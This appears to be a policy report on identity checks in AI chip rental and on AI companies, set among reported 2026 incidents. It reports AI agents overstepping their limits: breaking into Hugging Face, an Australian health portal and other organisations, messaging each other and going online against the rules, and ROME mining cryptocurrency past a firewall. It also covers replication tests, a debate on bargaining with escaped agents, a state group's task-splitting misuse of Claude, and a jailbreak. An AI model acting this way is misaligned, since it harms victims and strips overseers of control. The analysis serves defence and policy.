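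An employee can't look into a customer in twenty-five seconds. The seller could still have run an automatic check when the customer opened the account, and a bank or card company will have checked many of the people who pay by transfer or card. Payment in cryptocurrency can remove the bank's or card company's check. A seller that accepts it and asks only for an email address has almost no information about the customer to give the police.

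The method of payment also affects how much reason a seller has to check who its customers are. A seller that takes cards can lose money if a customer uses a stolen one, and a seller that lets 160 chips run for a month before it sends a bill risks $316,000. Payment in advance by cryptocurrency, which nobody can reverse, removes nearly all of this risk. In the inequality from the first section, L falls to almost zero, so the seller has less reason to check identities even though the possible harm to outsiders stays the same.

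Marketplaces and brokers add another layer by connecting customers with machines that belong to other companies. In *Hydra Host*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel reviewed a broker of that name and found that its platform left out much of what a customer would need to tell whose machines it was renting. The broker had no independent certificate of its security practices and had lost some business with Fortune 500 companies as a result. Reputation clearly gives a broker a reason to protect its customers' data, but a large company that wants its own files kept safe has little reason to care whether the broker checked the customer on the next server.

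SemiAnalysis heard of customers who divided up the clusters they had rented and sublet the parts. This hides the final user from the original seller, just as buying through a reseller does.

The number of sellers weakens whatever checks exist. SemiAnalysis counted more than 100 companies renting out AI chips when it still saw a buyers' market. According to its *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, many of the smaller ones have little experience running datacenters and pay more for capital than the four biggest, Crusoe, Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave. These smaller companies have machines to pay off and probably few staff to spare for checking customers.

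Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false identity gets past a typical seller's check only 5 percent of the time. If the checks are independent of each other, an applicant who tries 100 sellers has a 99 percent chance of getting past at least one. The actual chance would be lower, because a forgery that fails at one seller is more likely to fail at the next. Sellers could greatly reduce it by telling one another about refused applications, which takes each of them little effort. But competitors have no obvious reason to set up such a system by themselves, since most of the benefit goes to people outside the trade.

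### Checks that a seller can afford

The Bureau estimates that an identity check costs $39 per customer. That is more than the first hour of renting a server with eight H100s, which costs about $22 at the October transaction price. The expense is a burden for sellers whose customers are students and hobbyists trying out a model for an afternoon.

The cost is trivial for bigger customers. A seller willing to spend 1 percent of its revenue on checks could verify each customer who had spent $3,900. An agent that rented all 20 servers on one account would reach that amount in about nine hours. If it used 20 accounts with one server each, each account would reach it in just over a week. The agent could keep opening new accounts, but it would have to move a very large model each time, and the seller could watch for groups of new accounts whose servers constantly exchange data.

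A delayed identity check of this kind would leave most small customers alone. This would address the most practical objection to identity checks in this market, that they cost too much and annoy people who rent a single machine. The delayed check would not stop an attack that needs only a few hours of computing power, and it would work only if sellers applied the limit to related accounts together.

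Early 2026 would have been a good time for sellers to start requiring proof of identity, because they could demand larger advance payments and choose the customers and dates that suited them. SemiAnalysis found on-demand chips of every type sold out, and half of the sellers it asked had no H100s or newer H200s left for a customer who wanted 64 chips. The price of H100s on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. An agent looking for 160 chips might well have failed because none were free, but nobody can rely on scarcity as a safeguard.

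### How well AI agents cope with identity checks

*RepliBench* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures four abilities an AI agent would need to replicate itself: getting resources such as money and computing power, copying a model's files out of the place where they are kept, installing the copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The institute wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and gave them to five leading models. Some of the tasks involved passing identity checks.

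The strongest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Given ten attempts at each task, it scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in 9 when the institute counted only the hardest versions. The models could start machines at cloud companies and copy model files out of systems with simple protections, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would survive for long. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves.

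Allowing ten attempts raises such scores a lot, since an agent that succeeds at a task only 7 percent of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Whether this is a fair measure depends on whether the agent could realistically try that often. With more than 100 sellers, a failed application sets an agent back little, so ten attempts are realistic. But if a failed attempt to copy a model's files alerts the company that owns them, the agent may not get a second attempt.

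The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows that success rates on its replication tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. The tests took place in simplified, controlled settings, and the institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. The 60 percent is also an average, and the success rate for the whole process could be much lower. If replication took four independent steps and an agent had a 60 percent chance of completing each, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time.

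These results give some support to Egan and Heim, who expected identity checks to hinder an AI system looking for computing power. In early 2025 the checks were among the obstacles that models handled worst. But much more capable models have come out since, and the tests measured only what an agent can do alone. A person who agrees to help the agent, or is deceived by it, can pass the check under his own name. Even then the check is worth having, because the police will have someone to question.

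### Chips outside datacenters

An agent refused by every rental company might buy chips or have someone buy them, but the price is a serious obstacle for large models. In China, one seller offered a complete H100 server for 3.4 million yuan in September 2026, while the highest rent for one around Shanghai was 85,000 yuan a month, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. SMM warns that a single offer is weak evidence of the general price. At these prices, a buyer would pay 40 months' rent upfront, and 20 servers would cost 68 million yuan to buy, compared with 1.7 million a month to rent.

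The buyer also has to house the servers. Wijk thought that a runaway agent could set up small datacenters in ordinary office buildings, and that their power use would be hard to track. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the eight chips in one server draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric heaters. That supports his point for one or two servers. The chips in all 20 servers would draw up to 112 kilowatts, roughly as much as 90 American homes use on average, and would also need cooling. A landlord or an electricity company could notice that much power use in an office if either had a reason to look.

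Gaming cards are cheaper and far more widespread. SMM reports that one Chinese platform rented out Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 1.92 yuan an hour, and a university charged 1.2 yuan for the same card. Each card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a 10-terabyte model would need more than 400 of them, along with dozens of machines to hold them. A small model can run on one or two. Identity checks at datacenters don't apply to people who already own such a card. Buying back or confiscating millions of the cards would mostly affect people who play games.

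Governments can track sales of new AI chips more closely than they tracked sales of old ones, so the untracked chips will become outdated, as Wijk expected. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from smaller models. Authorities could plausibly keep track of every site with a thousand advanced chips. Sites with a hundred would be much harder to track, and a machine with ten could be in almost any room. Identity checks at rental companies can therefore do the most against agents that depend on very large models, and they will become less effective as models of the same ability fit on fewer chips.

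## AI agents that broke into computers, and who noticed

An AI agent that can't rent or buy chips might break into other people's computers to use theirs. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into other people's computers several times, but mostly to look for answers to tasks their developers had set them in training or in tests.

Most of the dates below come from the companies themselves, in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Australian dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The earliest case involves ROME, an agent trained by a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI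 agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* quotes the team's description of the incident.

| Machines | Date of the activity | Who noticed, and when | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ROME team's own training machines | By December 2025 | The team, during training | Traced the security alerts to the agent |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Stopped its cyber tests and began telling the victims on 27 July |
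| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI's agent) | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Emailed the agency on 10 September |
| OpenAI's research systems | 26 June to 4 July | OpenAI, 27 June and 5 July | Let the test continue, then took the affected service offline |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Cut off access, told the police and went public on 16 July |
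| OpenAI's research systems again | 9–19 July | OpenAI, 19 July | Stopped the test and linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Of the five outside organisations in the table, only Hugging Face is known to have discovered its break-in by itself. The others learned of theirs from the company whose agent broke in.

Anthropic and OpenAI found the older break-ins by searching records of their agents' actions, Anthropic across 141,006 test runs and OpenAI across billions of runs. Such a search is possible only if the developer keeps the records and is willing to look. If a criminal runs an open-weight model, or an agent copies itself onto rented chips, nobody will search the records for the victims. They would have to notice the break-in themselves, which most of the victims in these cases failed to do.

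### Hugging Face and the warnings at OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. It uses an AI model to sort security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the intrusion. The blogger Dubach, summarising the company's later technical report, writes that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. They had entered its main systems on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

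Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its stolen credentials. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack material and could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. A small company without chips or specialists would probably have needed much longer.

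Hugging Face had strong reasons to look for intruders, since the agents took its private code and some internal data, and its business depends on other companies trusting it with theirs. But it could not tell whose agents they were. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's staff had found while investigating a separate alarm. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

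OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared software service and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. The agents then overloaded the service, and after another alarm on 5 July OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the faults it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents found another way onto the internet the next day.

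Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders in charge of incidents did not understand at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms, so better detection alone would not have prevented the attack. The staff on duty had to weigh the value of a running test against a risk that, in June, seemed limited to OpenAI's own research systems. The operator's own loss (L in the first section) looked small, and the possible harm to outsiders wasn't part of the calculation.

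Both companies also had better safeguards but had switched them off for the tests to measure what the models could do. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, and Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. Switching safeguards off is a sensible way to test a model if the isolation holds, but it meant that both companies were monitoring their paying customers more closely than their own experiments.

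The agents launched part of the attack from a machine at Modal, a cloud company, where a customer had left an application open to the internet, so this was also a small case of stolen compute. In a statement that Willison quotes, Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said the agents had not compromised Modal's platform or the barriers between its customers, and OpenAI agrees. His defence reflects the usual view among cloud companies that their job is to keep customers apart and leave each to secure its own software. That division of responsibility gives little protection to a third company attacked from a careless customer's machine.

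### Break-ins that the victims missed

Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. It found three incidents involving six test runs. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

The most serious break-in affected a company that happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target. The model obtained login credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another test, a model published harmful code on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The registry's automatic security checks then removed the code. This let the registry's operator stop the harm without knowing where the code came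 from, but the code had already stolen a security company's credentials. In the third incident, the model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had noticed anything. But they may not be typical. Anthropic says its models got in by basic means such as weak passwords, and a company with weak passwords is unlikely to have good monitoring. A well-run datacenter would probably do better, as Hugging Face did against a much more capable attack.

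In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. When the agent couldn't get the data from one public body, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the Australian agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It read internal file names and unpublished aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the official investigation to find out why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

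| Stage | Dates (2026) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in until OpenAI recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Recorded until OpenAI emailed the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email until the agency read it | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
| Read until the agency confirmed the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 |
| Total | 19 June to 15 September | 88 |

Better monitoring at either organisation could have shortened the first stage, but the 29 days that followed resulted from OpenAI's choices, or at least its procedures. OpenAI said it spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a public tip inbox that the agency's staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator first heard nine days after the email. Anthropic, by comparison,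 contacted its victims three days after identifying all three incidents.

A company has a reason to delay embarrassing news, especially if the victim would never find out otherwise. A legal deadline for telling victims would limit such delays and create little extra work for honest companies, which have to investigate these incidents anyway. The deadline would have no effect on a company that never searches its records, so the law would also need to set how often developers must search them. The Australian taskforce is considering whether OpenAI committed an offence and whether existing law can deal with AI agents at all.

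### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is the clearest case so far of an AI agent stealing computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how its developers trained it to carry out long software tasks by running commands in sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). Tom's Hardware quotes the paper's passage on safety, which describes dangerous behaviour that nobody had asked for and the tasks did not require. The agent had used chips set aside for its training to mine cryptocurrency. According to The Block, it had also bypassed part of the firewall by opening a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address.

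Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the mining attempt set off internal security alarms. The team at first took the alerts for an ordinary problem, such as a badly configured firewall or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across training runs with no clear pattern. The team then compared the alert times with their records of the agent's actions and found that the suspicious traffic consistently appeared while the agent was running code.

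So the network traffic revealed the agent, although the team's software could also report how much of the machines' resources each sandbox was using. A small diversion of chips is easy to overlook. An agent that took over one server with eight H100s for eight hours would cause a loss of about $175 at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per chip-hour. Mining keeps chips busy, as training does, so a simple measure of chip use might look normal. An agent that used stolen chips for its own calculations and sent nothing outside would be even harder to catch.

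ROME's mining is relevant to whether a runaway agent could pay to rent computing power, because an agent that mines cryptocurrency on stolen chips gets both computing power and a currency that some rental companies accept. The mining does not by itself show that ROME had a plan for the money, and the account comes from ROME's developers.

The team had good reason to investigate because it was losing chip time it needed for training and was worried about its legal position. It could also compare the firewall's alerts with records of the agent's actions. A cloud company whose customer's agent behaved this way would normally have only the alerts and would have to ask the customer for the other records.

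### What security standards ask of a datacenter

Security standards cover whom an operator lets in, what activity it records and how it responds to an alarm. Few private operators have to follow them by law, but many do because a customer's contract requires it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes three of the best-known standards.

| Standard | What it asks for | Who requires it |
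|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | A programme for managing risks and for detecting and recovering from attacks | Voluntary for private companies |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A documented way of assessing risks and choosing protections, which an outside auditor can certify | Voluntary, but many business customers ask for the certificate |
| SOC 2 | An auditor's report on how the company protects customers' data and services | Voluntary, but many business customers ask for the report |
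| NIST SP 800-53 | A large catalogue of protections, including access controls, activity logs and plans for incidents | US federal agencies, for their own systems and the cloud services they use |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Protection of sensitive government information held by contractors | US defence contracts that involve such information |

Contracts can put pressure on an operator. The chip broker Hydra Host, for example, lost customers because it lacked a certificate. But customers mainly ask for protection of their own data and service. Services Australia was not a customer of OpenAI's research department, so it had no contract under which it could demand that OpenAI control its agents. US defence contracts require suppliers to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the reports go to the government as the customer.

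*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a datacenter that belongs to one company and only trains advanced AI models. It finds that the standards work well in the ordinary datacenters they were written for and that many of their requirements still apply, but they leave several gaps.

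- Ordinary defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving the datacenter. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data move between the machines inside, where the usual inspection points don't exist.
- An intruder who reaches the systems that manage the machines can spread through the whole cluster.
- AI chips and network equipment come with a lot of built-in software, and buyers have little power to demand better security because there are so few suppliers.
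- Training produces checkpoints, saved copies of the unfinished model that a thief could carry away. Existing standards don't say enough about how to protect them.
- Spies may be able to pick up signals that equipment gives off, a danger that the standards rarely address outside classified facilities.

The foundation also found that operators lack a common vocabulary for incidents such as model theft or sabotage of training. Until there is a standard for AI datacenters, it recommends that operators start from NIST's strictest set of protections and add what AI clusters need. It also wants them to write plans for incidents specific to AI.

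Such a plan might have changed what OpenAI did on 27 June. The foundation observes that deciding when to contain an incident is harder because lost computing time is valuable. At $2.74 per chip-hour, stopping a training run on 20,000 chips would waste about $1.3 million of computing power a day. An employee on night duty will hesitate to do that over an ambiguous alarm. A written rule about who may stop a run, and on what evidence, makes the decision easier to make and to defend afterwards.

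The foundation's analysis is less helpful on agents that break out. It focuses mainly on foreign states and disloyal insiders, and its examples of AI incidents are things that people do to a model, such as stealing it or corrupting its training data. Like a disloyal employee, an agent gets its access from the company itself. Existing standards already cover much of what went wrong in the July attack. OpenAI had let many agents share one set of login details, and it now lists separation between systems, strong logins and minimal access among the basics that remain vital. Following those standards more strictly would probably have done more to prevent the attack than closing the gaps on the foundation's list. The analysis also doesn't cover shared datacenters, where a company like Modal has to deal with agents it didn't create.

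### Whether to hunt escaped agents

The agents in the 2026 break-ins ran on systems that their developers controlled, so OpenAI and Anthropic could stop them by ending the tests. If an agent copied its model onto hacked machines in other datacenters, ending the test would not stop the copies. Ngo and Wijk debated in 2024 whether governments could shut down every such copy. Some people in the AI safety debate now argue that governments shouldn't try very hard.

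They think a hunt would probably fail against agents that are good at hacking, and that it would require several governments to cooperate on difficult cyber operations. They also doubt that the agents would be hostile. An escaped agent might take more computing power only to do well on the tasks its developers trained it to do. If people treated it as an enemy, later and more capable systems might learn to expect the same, which would make future conflicts worse.

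They would rather open a communication channel with the agents and ask to speak to a representative. People would explain that the break-ins were crimes and had frightened them, and would admit their own part in setting impossible tasks. The agents would return voluntarily in exchange for a promise that nobody would delete them, and perhaps some computing time of their own.

The July attack offers this view some support. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's newest model stopped without being told to, but its oldest model in the three incidents kept attacking even after recognising that the target was real. An agent without a hostile aim can therefore still do a lot of damage.

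Critics reply that such an offer rewards the behaviour it is meant to end. If agents get concessions only after they become frightening, they have a reason to become frightening, and they may find worse threats than hacking a datacenter. An agent could also try to seize what it wants and accept the deal only if that fails. Supporters answer that people bargain with dangerous opponents all the time and usually gain more than they lose. That may be true of opponents who keep their word and can be held to it, but nobody yet knows how to make an agreement with one copy of an agent binding on thousands of others.

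Another objection is that criminals may release such agents, using open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Copies that were better at surviving would gradually make up more of the population, whatever their original instructions. A promise of safe return would offer little to agents that had no developer to return to.

A company whose machines are occupied has to act before this argument is settled, and it can, because removing an agent from a server doesn't require anyone to destroy the model. Hugging Face cut off access and rebuilt its machines. OpenAI stopped using the model mainly responsible and moved the saved versions into restricted storage, where they still exist. An operator can clear its machines, keep the records and tell the police and the developer without ruling out a later negotiation. Governments face a harder choice if copies are running on machines that nobody can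 find. An offer to talk might then be worth making, but only alongside the search, because agents that face no risk of discovery have little reason to come back.

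## AI companies and their harmful paying customers

OpenAI and Anthropic could trace their own agents' break-ins because they kept records of what the agents did. They can look for harmful customers in a similar way because they can read what their customers ask, unlike companies that only rent out machines.

Anthropic has published much of the detailed evidence on how an AI company uses this advantage, and nearly all the figures on abuse below come from the company. It chooses which cases to publish, describes them as notable rather than typical, and competes with some of the companies it accuses.

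### An espionage group posing as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation on its service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

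The group had built a system around Claude Code that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to separate copies of the model. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, but the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In one typical sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.

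The cover story worked for a while, but Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, and it told the authorities and some of the victims. It did not publish the number of accounts or when the group began, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers worked unnoticed.

A monitor that judged one request at a time would probably have allowed most of these requests. The signs of an attack were in the combination of requests, which a company can see only if it stores its customers' requests and links them. Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that flag dangerous requests, and it started working on ways to detect automated attacks earlier. The attackers also had trouble with the model's output, which often exaggerated its findings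 and sometimes included passwords that did not work.

### Misuse cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists some of them alongside GTG-1002.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | How long it ran | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | The sustained attack triggered detection | Start unpublished; ten days of bans after detection | Number unpublished |
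| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | Not stated | About three weeks on one stolen key | Number unpublished |
| A hacktivist attacking European political parties | Not stated | A month | Not stated; he used stolen keys |
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside researchers | Not stated | One |
| Dating apps with AI models posing as people | Not stated | At least two weeks | Number unpublished |

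Only one of these cases includes the number of accounts closed. Readers also can't work out from the published cases what share of abusers Anthropic catches, because the cases don't include the ones it missed. Outside evidence supports parts of some cases. Microsoft, for example, had described in July 2026 the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group.

A Chinese app studio used an AI model to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, and they talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users for messages and matches. Its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. In a few sampled conversations, the harm came up in the model's written reasoning, but the model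 kept playing its role.

Biology raises a similar problem, because the same research can lead to a medicine or a weapon. One user had Claude write an entire grant application, in about an hour, for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic's customer was not this user but a reseller, whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In two other cases, researchers were redesigning toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of that work through, as intended, because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons. The company closed those accounts for evading its regional restrictions.

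Anthropic concluded that it can't reliably infer a user's intentions from technical questions of this kind, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. An AI company's ability to read its customers' requests is therefore a limited advantage, because it also needs to know who is making the most ambiguous ones.

### Copying models through thousands of accounts

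Distillation means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with it. None of the three had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

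By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. They mostly reached Claude through proxy services, the same kind of reseller that deals in stolen keys. These services also open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. The table gives the published figures for five of the companies. The last column gives requests per account over the period for which Anthropic published both numbers.

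| Company | Volume and period (2026) | Fraudulent accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 on the busiest days | About 860 at the peak |
| Moonshot | 23 million, May to July | 5,380 | About 6 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Not given | – |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 273 | At least 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

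An account that sends six or 13 requests a day looks like a light user's. Moonshot's accounts may have carried other traffic, but per-account limits would still have done little to stop its network. Anthropic looks for accounts that share signs of belonging to a proxy service, then tries to trace the whole group to one organisation. It has also trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Alibaba's requests, for instance, all contained the same prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning.

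Banning accounts did not always end a campaign. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. A company may close many accounts because it enforces its rules well or because accounts are very easy to register, and both are probably true here to some degree.

Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to stop the copying, because it helps rivals build competing models and involves stolen payment cards. Much of the damage falls under L, the operator's own loss, in the inequality from the first section. OpenAI has the same interest. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek's staff had found ways around its restrictions. The companies' response to copying is therefore weak evidence of how hard an AI company would work to protect strangers. Stopping the copying does have some benefit for others, though, because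 the same kind of proxy network gave the dating-app studio its access to Claude.

### Who has to show identification

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from China, Russia or Iran, and says it bans accounts that fail to do so. PixelMind AI (2026), a minor news site, reports that Anthropic's privacy policy effective from 8 July 2026 lets it collect an image of a government-issued identity document, the ID number and the date of birth.

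OpenAI's identity check depends on which model the customer wants. In April 2025 it introduced verification for organisations that use its most advanced models through an API. Someone at the organisation submits a government-issued ID from a country that OpenAI supports, and one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 the company added Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals do more with its models once they have verified their identity. A company can apply for a whole team. OpenAI may have changed the details of both schemes since.

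Requiring a check for the best model inconveniences every honest customer who wants to use it, but the check happens before any harm. Anthropic's approach leaves ordinary customers alone but gives an abuser unrestricted use of the service until something looks wrong. That may be acceptable against a campaign that needs months of answers from the model, but it does much less against quick data theft, which took some of the thieves in Anthropic's cases only two or three hours.

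Anthropic limits access to the strongest hacking abilities by selling one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public, and its classifiers block most requests connected with hacking, including many harmless ones. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release to vetted partners.

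Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic concedes that this rule has real costs with customers. Businesses often want a supplier to delete their questions at once, and a company that agrees loses much of its ability to find abuse later. Anthropic accepted some lost sales (S in the inequality) without a law requiring it to, at least for its most dangerous public model.

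### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times (2026).

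Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running, although Lutnick had not told it to switch the two models off for Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick sends the order; Anthropic suspends both models | 0 |
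| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 for listed organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide | 19 |

More than 100 US companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 again after 26 June, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) adds that the suspension had weakened the cyber defences of US allies.

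The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic showed the findings to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security. She called them ordinary defensive work and "not a jailbreak", according to Fortune (2026). A jailbreak is a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Amazon would not discuss what it had told the government.

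To get the models back, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. Some of these commitments extended work begun before the order.

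None of these measures establishes a customer's nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. The order had required Anthropic to check who its customers were, but the government lifted it after Anthropic changed what the model would answer. Changing the model was probably a better remedy for a jailbreak, since American criminals could have used the technique as easily as foreign ones.

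The case is good evidence that government pressure can make an AI company act quickly. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company complied within hours when the government issued an order with penalties attached. It was preparing to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, so losing its best product indefinitely would have cost it far more than most fines.

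It is weaker evidence that the pressure was well targeted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether a model's reply to a foreigner counts as an export. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic benefits from slower procedures, but so do customers whose work depends on a model that could suddenly become unavailable.

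A company that already knew its customers' nationalities might have kept serving Americans during those 19 days. The threat of another order therefore gives AI companies a commercial reason to collect identity documents, even if they doubt that doing so prevents much abuse.

### Stolen identities and open models

Criminals already have ways around identity checks. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking hacker in one of Anthropic's cases, used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, complete the verification steps and store the verified accounts. He also sent victims to copies of verification pages that passed everything on to the real service. When a victim completed the identity check, the hacker took over the verified session and kept the victim's documents. The same approach should work against AI companies, though none of these accounts were with them.

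The price of a false identity may not deter a large campaign. Suppose a verified account costs $50 on the criminal market (an invented figure) and Alibaba had needed 10,000 of them for its 151 million exchanges. The accounts would have cost $500,000, or about a third of a cent per exchange. A state intelligence service could get genuine passports from its own government instead of buying accounts.

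Even so, the checks make abuse harder to repeat. Without a check, a banned customer needs only a new email address and another card to return. If every account required a different person's document, a network like Moonshot's would need 5,380 people's documents, and replacements for any that Anthropic recognised. A document used twice also links two accounts that otherwise seem unrelated.

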